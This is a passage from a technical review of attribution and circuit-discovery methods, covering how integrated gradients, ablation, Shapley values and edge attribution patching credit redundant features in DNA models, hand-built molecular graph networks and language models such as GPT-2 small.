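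Extremal perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. Like a learned inclusion mask, it can do this with only one of two redundant patches, and it usually selected just one. Khakzar and colleagues say that the other methods mostly credited both, although three of them also had negative correlations.

Guided backpropagation had the highest correlation, but it also gave a lot of credit to the irrelevant patch. GradCAM, which uses the activity of a late layer, had a modest positive correlation and gave the irrelevant patch little credit. Some methods therefore credit both redundant patches only because they credit everything, so a test of redundancy also needs an irrelevant feature. Without one, a method that gave every feature the same score would pass.

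The correlation is a poor measure of how evenly a method divides credit. Suppose a method gives the two patches 0.51 and 0.49 on half of the images, and 0.49 and 0.51 on the rest. It divides the credit almost equally, but its correlation is −1. A method that always gives the first patch nine times as much as the second can have a correlation of +1. So the correlation of 0.21 for integrated gradients doesn't show that it divided the credit unevenly.

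The integrated gradients result of 0.53 for the irrelevant patch is also hard to interpret. The design ensures that this patch has almost no effect when it is fully present or fully absent, but integrated gradients also uses gradients at blends of patch and baseline, where the design doesn't prevent the patch from affecting the output.

### Removing more than one pixel

Ancona and colleagues compared attributions with the change in a trained network's output when they removed a set of features. They could compute this change directly, without planting any features.

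On the image of a zero, single ablation did better for small sets of features and integrated gradients did better for large ones. To test whether this holds generally, they chose 100 random sets of n features in each input and calculated the correlation between the sum of each set's scores and the change in output from removing the whole set. They varied n from 1 to about 80% of the features and averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs from each dataset.

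Single ablation has a perfect correlation when n is 1, because its scores are the effects of removing one feature. In every experiment, this correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Ancona and colleagues therefore recommend single ablation for finding the few most important features, and integrated gradients or DeepLIFT for effects that involve many features together.

The OR network shows why. Scores of 0 correctly predict the effect of removing either feature alone, and scores of ½ add up to the effect of removing both.

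On Inception V3, a large network for classifying photographs, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the direction of the change. A photograph with thousands of blanked-out pixels is also unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may reveal little about how it classifies ordinary photographs. Tests with planted features avoid this problem.

### More realistic DNA

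Random DNA with a few inserted motifs is much simpler than a genome, where motifs tend to occur together and in particular places. In *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje started from real 400-letter stretches of DNA that are accessible to proteins in one of five human cell types. They located the motifs with software, shuffled the sequences to destroy any motifs the software had missed, and put the located motifs back in their original positions.

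The sequences labelled inaccessible also contained motifs, so a network couldn't succeed just by detecting a motif. Prakash and colleagues trained two networks for each cell type and ranked the letters of up to 10,000 sequences by the size of each letter's score. A good method would rank the letters inside motifs highest.

DeepLIFT tended to do best, followed by in silico mutagenesis. This is a good result for single ablation, but the experiment didn't separate sequences with redundant motifs from the rest, so it doesn't show how well mutagenesis handled redundancy. Prakash and colleagues suggest two reasons why mutagenesis did worse than DeepLIFT. Changing one letter may not be enough to disrupt some motifs, and some planted motifs may have no effect because the surrounding sequence lacks something they need. In the second case, a low score would be correct.

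The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because planting a motif doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. The networks also ranked an accessible sequence above an inaccessible one only 77% to 85% of the time.

Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient times input, even though it is meant to overcome saturation. Prakash and colleagues ruled out using too few steps as the cause because 10 and 20 steps gave nearly identical results. That check is weak, since both 10 and 20 can be too few. But they also found that the log-odds behaved erratically along the straight-line path, sometimes moving further from their final value before reaching it. This supports their explanation that the fractional letters on the path cause the problem.

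Two findings from the 2017 simulation need revising. Adding RevealCancel to DeepLIFT made little difference here, and the choice of baseline mattered more. Averaging over shuffled sequences consistently worked better than using background letter frequencies, the main baseline in the earlier simulation. Using more than 20 shuffles brought little further improvement.

A variant of GradCAM also did poorly, although it had done well in an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues, where the network only had to find a TAL1 motif in 1,000 letters. Prakash and colleagues think that single filters in the first layer could recognise such a short motif on their own. A method may therefore do well on a simple simulation because the network had little to learn.

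### Networks with hand-set weights

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of their 14 main networks by hand instead of training them. Each network recognises one group of atoms in a molecule, which they call a pattern. Pattern 12, for example, is a carbon atom with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to another atom, a group found in aldehydes.

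These are *graph neural networks*, which represent a molecule as atoms connected by bonds. In each layer, every atom receives a message from each of its neighbours. The message is the product of three numbers, one from the sending atom, one from the receiving atom and one from the bond, so it is zero unless all three match the pattern the layer detects. The receiving atom adds up its messages, usually subtracts a threshold, and sets any negative result to zero. Several layers together can recognise a large pattern piece by piece.

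Matuszek and colleagues checked the networks on molecules from PubChem, a public database, and found no errors. Each network rejected more than 5 million molecules that lacked its pattern.

Within one copy of a pattern, the atoms combine as an AND because the network needs all of them. If a molecule has several copies, the copies combine as an OR. The researchers built this OR in two ways. One takes the maximum over every place the pattern could be. The other uses the smooth OR, 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab, for two copies whose strengths a and b are each capped at 1. The smooth OR stays flat once either copy reaches full strength.

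For each molecule that contained the pattern, they calculated how often an atom in the pattern received a higher score than an atom outside it. The result is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 on average for a random one. The atoms outside the pattern are the irrelevant features required to test redundancy.

| Method | Mean score, maximum | Mean score, smooth OR | Patterns always ranked perfectly, smooth OR |
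|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 11 of 14 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 2 of 14 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0 of 14 |
| Gradient, absolute value | 0.972 | 0.500 | 0 of 14 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 | 0 of 14 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 1 of 14 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0 of 14 |

The smooth-OR results confirm the older argument about saturation. The output is flat at the full input, so the two methods that use only the gradient at that point do no better than guessing on any of the 14 patterns. Integrated gradients is almost perfect on the same networks.

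The results for the maximum confirm that it passes gradients to only one copy. The difference between the maximum and the smooth OR is largest for Pattern 10, a carbon with one hydrogen and three other neighbours, probably because many molecules contain several such carbons. Integrated gradients scores 0.870 on this pattern with the maximum and 1.000 with the smooth OR. Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values from a random selection of orders, scores 0.996 and 0.997 respectively.

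These scores measure only the ranking. If one copy received a hundredth as much credit as another, the ranking would still be perfect as long as the irrelevant atoms received even less. So WOMBAT shows that integrated gradients can find redundant copies, but not that it divides the credit between them evenly.

Shapley value sampling did worse on larger patterns. It ranked the atoms perfectly in only 3 of 22 molecules with Pattern 3, while integrated gradients did so in all 22. Sampling more orders improved the results. A likely reason is that in an AND, only the last part added raises the output, so each order gives all the credit to one part and a large pattern needs many orders. If so, the errors come from the sampling and not from the Shapley value itself.

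The two lowest-scoring methods are specific to graph networks. PGExplainer scores each bond from the final-layer values of the two atoms it connects. In these networks most atoms end with values of zero, so it often can't distinguish relevant bonds from irrelevant ones. GNNExplainer depends heavily on its settings, and a search through 50,000 combinations of them found none that explained even one chosen molecule with Pattern 14.

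### Why integrated gradients credits the wrong carbon

With the smooth OR, integrated gradients ranked the atoms imperfectly in 214 of 99,029 molecules, or about 0.2%. Pattern 4 appears in 173 of those 214, and the method failed on 15% of all molecules containing that pattern. Matuszek and colleagues could trace the cause because the weights are known.

Pattern 4 includes a nitrogen atom and three carbons attached to it. In some molecules, this nitrogen has a fourth carbon that the pattern doesn't require. The network handles the two cases by separate routes, one that recognises a nitrogen with three carbon neighbours and one that recognises a nitrogen with four. The second route blocks the first, so only one is active at a time.

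With all the other atoms fully present, the fourth carbon has this effect:

| Fourth carbon | Three-carbon route | Four-carbon route | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | On | Off | 1 |
| Partly present | Blocked | Too weak | Can fall to 0 |
| Fully present | Blocked | On | 1 |

The network's output is the same whether the carbon is present or absent, so the carbon is irrelevant under the network's rule. But the output does depend on the carbon at intermediate values between absent and present, which is where integrated gradients computes its gradients.

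The calculation for the straight line is short. At a fraction α of the way from the all-zero baseline, the two atoms and the bond in each message are all scaled by α, so the message is α³. The nitrogen receives four of these, and the unit that detects a fourth carbon subtracts a threshold of 3:

u = max(0, 4α³ − 3)

This unit switches on at α = 0.909, when α³ exceeds ¾. Above that value, a slight increase in the fourth carbon raises u at the rate α², which raises the output once the later layers are active too. In one molecule, the carbon's gradient rises sharply at about α = 0.96 and peaks near 0.98. The carbon ends up with more credit than two atoms that do belong to the pattern.

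A narrow peak like this needs many steps to measure accurately. Matuszek and colleagues used their software's default number, so the 15% might change with more steps. But the calculation shows that the carbon's gradient is real, so more steps wouldn't remove it. Shapley values that treat each atom as a single feature never use a partly present atom, so they would avoid the problem, provided that the network follows its rule on incomplete molecules.

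Pattern 5 has a similar problem in 2 of 31 molecules. In one of them, a ring carbon outside the pattern gets more credit than some atoms in the pattern. One step in the network checks whether an atom has at least one neighbouring carbon of a certain kind. The pattern supplies one such neighbour, and the ring carbon helps a second neighbour qualify. This extra evidence changes the output slightly before the end of the path, where the output is still rising, but not at the full input.

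Both cases are concrete examples of a problem that Prakash and colleagues suspected with DNA, where inputs between the baseline and the real input can make integrated gradients misleading. They also show how the method can credit a patch that is irrelevant by the standard of Khakzar and colleagues, which is based only on inputs where each patch is fully present or fully absent.

### The same answers from a different network

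Matuszek and colleagues then used this mechanism to build a second network for Pattern 12. The original network has one layer, and integrated gradients applied to it ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules. The new network has six layers, and the extra ones mostly copy earlier results forward, but each copy also depends on whether the atom has a neighbour. Every bonded atom has one, so this condition changes nothing for a real molecule.

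Along the path from the baseline, however, these copying steps make the output depend on the strength of neighbouring atoms, so integrated gradients assigns some credit to atoms outside the pattern. The method ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of the molecules, although its mean score was still 0.97.

This doesn't contradict implementation invariance, because the two networks compute different functions, which agree on real molecules but not on partly present ones. The distinction doesn't much help a chemist who only runs the network on real molecules, because the two networks would appear identical and still have different attributions.

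Matuszek and colleagues built the leak into this network deliberately, and they stress that WOMBAT can't show how often such failures occur in trained networks. They also advise against using it to rank attribution methods, and another of their experiments supports that advice. They built a network by hand from a more conventional type of layer to detect both a fluorine atom bonded to another atom and a carbon double-bonded to oxygen. Integrated gradients scored 0.708 and never ranked the atoms perfectly in 9,999 molecules. The plain gradient did best, with 0.788 and three perfect rankings.

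Part of the reason is that this network represents oxygen internally as a list of zeros, the same as the blanked-out atom in the baseline. Moving from the baseline to the input therefore changes nothing for the oxygen, and integrated gradients gives it no credit. The atom next to the fluorine also gets too little credit, because the network's output depends on that atom being present but not on its type. Whether these scores are errors depends on whether "removing" an atom means setting its numbers to zero or deleting it from the molecule.

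WOMBAT did not test single ablation, but we can work out its results from the networks' rules. In a molecule with one copy of a pattern, blanking out any atom in the pattern lowers the output from 1 to 0, so ablation would rank all of the pattern's atoms above the irrelevant ones. In a molecule with two separate copies, every atom would score zero, like the two TAL1 motifs. The networks and molecules are public, so this would be easy to test.

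## Redundant components inside language models

Training sets the weights of a large language model, so its parts come without labels. To find out which parts produce a behaviour, researchers usually change one part at a time. If two parts are redundant, changing either one alone can show no effect even though both contribute, as can happen when a geneticist deletes one of two TAL1 motifs.

### Heads, circuits and patching

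A language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Most current models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token in the prompt and add to those numbers at each layer. An *attention head* copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. A block called an MLP then processes each token's list separately. A component's *activation* is the numbers it outputs.

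A *circuit* is a set of components and connections between them that carries out one task. The best-studied task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given the text "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Much of the early work on IOI used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections, or *edges*, in that model.

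*Activation patching* tests a component by replacing its activation with one from a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark.

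The *clean* prompt produces the behaviour under study, and the *corrupted* prompt is an altered version of it. The corrupted prompt is the baseline, so it has to switch off every redundant component, just as a shuffled DNA sequence has to lack every copy of a motif.

### Noising and denoising

Patching can go in two directions. *Noising* puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the behaviour breaks, so it is single ablation with a realistic replacement value. *Denoising* puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether the behaviour returns, so it is an insertion test.

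Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two on a small circuit in which components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output.

| Component patched | OR, noising | OR, denoising | AND, noising | AND, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No effect | Restores | Breaks | No effect |
| B | No effect | Restores | Breaks | No effect |
| C | Breaks | Restores | Breaks | Restores |

Noising misses A and B in an OR because whichever one keeps its clean value is enough for C. Denoising misses them in an AND because the other one is still corrupted. (The paragraph on OR in the paper twice has "denoising" where the logic requires "noising".)

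Denoising a late component can restore a behaviour that also depends on earlier ones. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to predict "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the prediction because its saved activation was computed using the head's output. The result therefore doesn't show that the neuron could make the prediction without the head.

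### The same tests with gradients

Let a₁ and a₂ be the activations of two heads, and let the output be their OR, min(1, a₁ + a₂). Both activations are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Each changes by 1, so each head's score equals its gradient. The following table compares this OR with an AND.

| Where the gradient is taken | OR: min(1, a₁ + a₂) | AND: max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|
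| Clean run, (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Corrupted run, (0, 0) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Average along the line between them | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The first row corresponds to noising and the second to denoising. The third is integrated gradients, which again gives the OR and the AND the same scores.

*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, uses the first row. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient at the clean run. The version for connections, *edge attribution patching* (EAP), estimates the effect of corrupting an edge from component u to component v as

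(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂zᵥ

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, L is a loss that rises as the behaviour gets worse, and the gradient is with respect to the input of v. Scoring all 32,491 edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas exact patching needs a separate run for each edge.

The estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares them with exact patching and reports an R² of only 0.27, so one set of scores explains about a quarter of the variation in the other. For several edges with large errors, the output changed quickly as the activation first moved away from its clean value, then levelled off. The gradient at the clean value therefore overestimated the effect.

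In the OR, however, exact noising also gives zero, so the zero is not an approximation error. A more accurate estimate of single-component effects would still miss both heads, as EAP does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls the gradient estimate unreliable wherever the gradient is close to zero at the clean activation, because the score is then small however much the activation matters. That is correct if "matters" includes what the head would do if the other head were absent.

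### What EAP-IG interpolates

Hanna and colleagues combine EAP with integrated gradients in a method they call EAP-IG. Its score for the edge from u to v is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂zᵥ, for k = 1 to m

The z and z′ without subscripts are the *embeddings* of the two prompts, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens when they enter the model. EAP-IG therefore blends the inputs and runs the whole model on each blend, which determines every head's activation.

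The heads' activations need not move in a straight line, or at the same pace, while the embeddings do. EAP-IG still multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, so completeness no longer holds for the heads' scores. In the OR, with α as the fraction of the way from the corrupted to the clean embeddings, the exact averages would be:

| How the activations rise | Score of each head | Sum |
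|---|---|---|
| a₁ = α, a₂ = α | 0.5 | 1 |
| a₁ = α, a₂ = α² | 0.618 | 1.236 |
| a₁ = α², a₂ = α² | 0.707 | 1.414 |
| a₁ = √α, a₂ = √α | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, a path method applied to the activations themselves would give the two heads scores of 0.618 and 0.382. EAP-IG gives them equal scores because their gradients are equal throughout, but these scores add up to more than the change in output, so the completeness check is no use here. EAP-IG still credits both redundant heads, which matters more for finding a circuit.

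Credit also depends on which blends the method samples. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In the first row, only the blends at 0.2 and 0.4 have a nonzero gradient, so each head gets 0.4. With two steps, the blends are at 0.5 and 1, and both heads would typically get zero, because the output levels off at 0.5. Averaging the gradients of the clean and corrupted runs gives each head 0.5 without using any blends.

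Hanna and colleagues tried these options on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Two steps did worse than five, but averaging the two ends did nearly as well as EAP-IG, which was better on only one task. The OR calculation suggests one reason, which is that redundant heads have their largest gradients at the corrupted end, but the experiment didn't test this. Implementations also differ in which blends they include. Hanna and colleagues describe one-step EAP-IG as equivalent to EAP, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that the two differ in the code of a widely used benchmark.

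Another variant, by Marks and colleagues, interpolates activations instead of embeddings. They designed it for circuits made of *sparse features*, which are patterns that a second network extracts from a model's activations and are often easier to interpret than single neurons. The method moves the components of one part of a layer from corrupted to clean values while the model runs on the clean prompt, then does the same for the next part. Two redundant heads in the same layer move together and get 0.5 each. If the second head is in a later layer and doesn't depend on the first, each head stays at 1 while the other moves. The output is then 1 along both paths, so both heads score zero. The variant can therefore miss a redundant pair that interpolating embeddings would find.

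Hanna and colleagues judged the methods by *faithfulness*, which measures how much of the model's behaviour remains when the circuit keeps its clean activations and everything outside it gets corrupted ones. EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits on all six tasks. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because they left out a crucial edge from the input to the first MLP. Results were similar on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B. But on IOI in GPT-2 small, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while exact patching exceeded 0.8.

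EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the exact patching effects than EAP's did, but they weren't consistently more accurate estimates of those effects. We should expect a larger error for redundant heads, because exact noising gives 0 and EAP-IG gives 0.5.

### Mueller's argument about circuits

Mueller argues that researchers who patch components one at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. He infers that neural networks contain a lot of redundancy, partly because engineers can remove many of a model's weights without much loss in performance. Many neurons in a layer also act at once, and some probably have similar effects on the same later component.

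Redundancy can also depend on the prompts. In one of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a component that predicts country names. The two neurons could look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions but would behave differently on questions from other fields. He therefore recommends varying both the data and the interventions.

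He mainly proposes using two kinds of intervention. A component belongs in the circuit if ablating it (noising) weakens the behaviour or if injecting its activation (denoising) produces the behaviour, so denoising finds components that noising misses. He suggests greedy searches over groups of components, because testing every group would take too long. He also suggests developing better methods on small artificial models with built-in redundancy.

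Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown that a large language model can have several components active at once that are each sufficient for the same effect. He expects that when an effect has several causes, their contributions will more often add up. Removing any one of them would then measurably change the effect, so ablating components one at a time would find them all.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

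Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such cases in GPT-2 small. (This is not the group behind FANS.) They divide a circuit into AND, OR and ADDER gates, each consisting of a receiving component and the components that send to it. In an ADDER gate, the senders combine as a plain sum. Their artificial OR gate computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x), where x is the sum of two heads' outputs. Shrikumar and colleagues' two-input network uses the same formula.

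A search for a small circuit can aim for faithfulness or completeness, which require different edges. A faithful circuit must reproduce the behaviour on its own, so it needs only one edge from each OR gate. A *complete* circuit contains everything that supports the behaviour, so removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. It needs every edge of each OR gate but only one from each AND gate. Both kinds of circuit need all the ADDER edges. Inclusion and occlusion masks on DNA differ in the same way.

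Chen and colleagues then work out which edges three types of search method can find:

| Direction and method | AND | OR | ADDER | Faithful | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising, greedy search | All | Some | All | Yes | No |
| Noising, gradient estimate | All | None | All | No | No |
| Noising, learned mask | All | Some | All | Yes | No |
| Denoising, greedy search | Some | All | All | No | Yes |
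| Denoising, gradient estimate | None | All | All | No | No |
| Denoising, learned mask | Some | All | All | No | Yes |

With noising, a greedy search keeps one of the two heads in an OR because it tests the second after removing the first. A learned mask also keeps one, as an inclusion mask does on DNA. Which head is kept depends on the search order or the mask's starting values. The gradient estimate finds neither head because it scores each edge with all the others active. The table covers plain EAP but not EAP-IG, which can credit both.

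Their remedy is to run each method in both directions. An edge that only noising finds counts as AND, an edge that only denoising finds counts as OR, and an edge that both find counts as ADDER. This classification needs two circuits of similar size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains ADDER edges that the denoising circuit was too small to include, and the procedure mislabels them as AND.

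To check the labels on IOI, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges leading to the same component and measured the change in the model's predictions. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage. Removing two ADDER edges did clearly more damage than removing one. These results match what the definitions predict and provide some of the evidence Mueller found missing, although only for one small, old model.

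Chen and colleagues also built circuits from both directions together, on IOI and two other tasks. Removing one of these circuits from the model did more damage than removing a noising circuit with the same number of edges, so the combined circuits were more complete. The gain was largest for EAP. Searches with different random seeds also agreed more closely. Faithfulness hardly changed for the greedy search and the learned mask, so Chen and colleagues describe the benefit as largely theoretical so far.

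For EAP, the combined procedure adds the score at the clean run to the score at the corrupted run. This sum is exactly twice the average of the two scores, which Hanna and colleagues had tested a year earlier, so both methods rank the edges identically. Each head in the OR gets a combined score of 1 (0 + 1), as does each head in the AND (1 + 0). But a head that adds 1 to a plain sum gets 2, because it scores 1 at both runs.

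This counting probably affects the measured share of each gate. The greedy search gave nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while EAP and the learned mask gave far fewer OR edges, and the learned mask also gave few AND edges. The shares therefore depend on the search method as much as on GPT-2. The size requirement also constrains them: if two circuits have the same number of edges, the number found only in the first equals the number found only in the second, so the procedure must find equal numbers of AND and OR edges whatever the model does.

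In the IOI circuit, some heads detect that a name occurs twice, "S-inhibition" heads make the model less likely to repeat that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. OR gates almost always received edges from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads (which continue patterns from earlier in the prompt) feeding one S-inhibition head. These edges seem to be backups for one another. AND gates usually combined different functions. For example, an induction head depended on both a head that detects duplicates and one that attends to the previous token.

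ADDER gates contributed most to the output. The last step was an ADDER gate in which three name movers added their results. Ablating one head at a time should therefore detect each of the three, provided no other head compensates for its removal.

### Backups that start only after an ablation

When researchers ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, "backup name mover" heads that had contributed little before began to do the same job. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar *self-repair* between whole attention layers during factual recall, where removing one layer increased the effect of another. Heimersheim and Nanda put this compensation at about 70%.

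In an OR gate, both heads are active before anyone intervenes. Here the backup is inactive while the main head works, which Mueller classifies as preemption, like Billy's rock arriving after Suzy's has broken the bottle. The difference matters for path attribution, as a small model shows. Let s be the signal that both heads read, a the main head's activation and b the backup's:

b = 0.7·s·(1 − a)

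y = a + b

In the clean run, s and a are 1, so b is 0 and y is 1. In the corrupted run, s, a, b and y are all 0. If s and a rise together in a straight line, the scores are:

| Test | Main head | Backup head |
|---|---|---|
| Noising | 0.3 | 0 |
| Denoising | 1 | 0 |
| Average gradient times change | 0.65 | 0 |
| Noising after the main head is gone | – | 0.7 |

The backup's activation is 0 at both ends of the path, so patching it in either direction changes nothing. EAP-IG also gives the backup no credit, because it multiplies the average gradient by the change in activation, which is zero. The backup switches on partway, reaching 0.175 at the midpoint, but switches off again before the end. In a real model, a backup head's activation may differ somewhat between the two prompts, so the head may get some credit. But a path between two unablated runs is not guaranteed to reveal it.

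The practical solution is to ablate the main head first and then repeat the search. Mueller considers backups easier to find than components that are redundant from the start, because the head already found shows where to begin. Ablation usually still reveals the main head, since 30% of a large effect is often enough to notice. But a ranking by ablation effect would understate its contribution, because it scores only 0.3 despite producing the whole output in the intact model above. *The Hydra Effect* warns against prioritising components by such scores.

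The 70% figure isn't constant. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablated individual heads in models of several families and sizes, using text from the full training distribution instead of one narrow task. Self-repair occurred throughout, but it was usually partial and varied a lot between prompts. Sometimes it more than made up for the lost effect, which would give a helpful head a negative ablation score.

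Some of the repair came from sources other than heads. Before predicting a token, a transformer rescales its list of numbers to a standard size. Removing a head can change the scaling factor and amplify everything that remains. Repair of this kind involves no backup component. Rushing and Nanda also identify small sets of neurons that offset the loss, a mechanism they call "anti-erasure".

It isn't clear why models do this. *The Hydra Effect* calls it surprising, because the repair protects against a kind of damage that never happens in normal use. Rushing and Nanda speculate that later layers have more left to do when an earlier one contributes less, citing evidence that successive layers gradually refine one prediction.

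### Larger and newer models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared circuit-finding methods on models up to Llama-3.1 8B, which has about 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Their main measure is the gap between a circuit's faithfulness and perfect faithfulness, accumulated over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. These are some of the results:

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Gemma-2 2B, IOI | Llama-3.1, IOI | Llama-3.1, hard science questions |
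|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG with blended embeddings did best on average over all models and tasks. Its advantage over EAP was large on Qwen but absent on Llama, where plain EAP did as well or better on four of the five tasks. Exact patching did surprisingly poorly on Qwen. The benchmark's creators suggest that it was run on too few examples because it is so slow, and that testing each edge alone can mispredict the effect of changing many together. A learned mask, which considers many edges at once, wasn't the best method either, so independent scoring can't be the only problem.

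The benchmark can't show whether a method finds both members of a redundant pair. A circuit needs only one of them to be faithful, and including the second uses up space that another edge could fill. A method that credits both may therefore score worse at small circuit sizes.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests redundancy more directly by trying every subset of a group of neurons that appears to explain a model's answer, in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative subsets that also explained the answer were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident. In one case, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with values from other inputs. A claim that neurons are redundant therefore has to state the type of ablation as well as the output scale.

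*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence against hidden backups. It used EAP-IG to find circuits for animacy in four models, then removed each circuit and searched again. The second search found almost nothing that could do the task. These models are therefore unlikely to have a strong, compact backup that EAP-IG can find. They could still have redundancy within the first circuit, because EAP-IG can include both heads of an OR from the start.

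Redundancy may grow with model size and training. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), a preprint, tracked the ability to copy text in models of four sizes. By the end of training, ablating any single head was no longer informative in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The smallest group of heads that had to be removed together to destroy copying grew from one or two in small models or early in training to three in large models late in training. These models are all tiny by 2026 standards, and the result needs confirmation on other abilities. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a theoretical reason to expect such redundancy. When data has a certain hierarchical structure, training favours symmetric solutions that spread predictive power over several components, which can then compensate for one another.

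Some newer methods avoid corrupted prompts because the choice of corrupted prompt can change the circuit. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead look for gradient patterns shared across many paraphrases. On GPT-2 small, their method's ten highest-ranked components all belonged to the known IOI circuit. But they compute every gradient on an intact run. If two heads have saturated the output in all the paraphrases, the gradients for both are always zero, and the method should miss them as EAP does.

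Papers also use "redundancy" to mean different things. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies Geneformer, a transformer that takes gene activity as input instead of text. When the researchers ablated features from the same biological pathway together, the joint effect was only 74% of the sum of the separate effects for pairs, and 59% for groups of three. They interpret this as each feature carrying a copy of the same information. But a joint effect below the sum points to an AND relationship, as it did for Toneyan and Koo's cooperative enhancers, whereas redundant features would produce a joint effect above the sum. The features may well overlap, but these ratios don't show that one can replace another.
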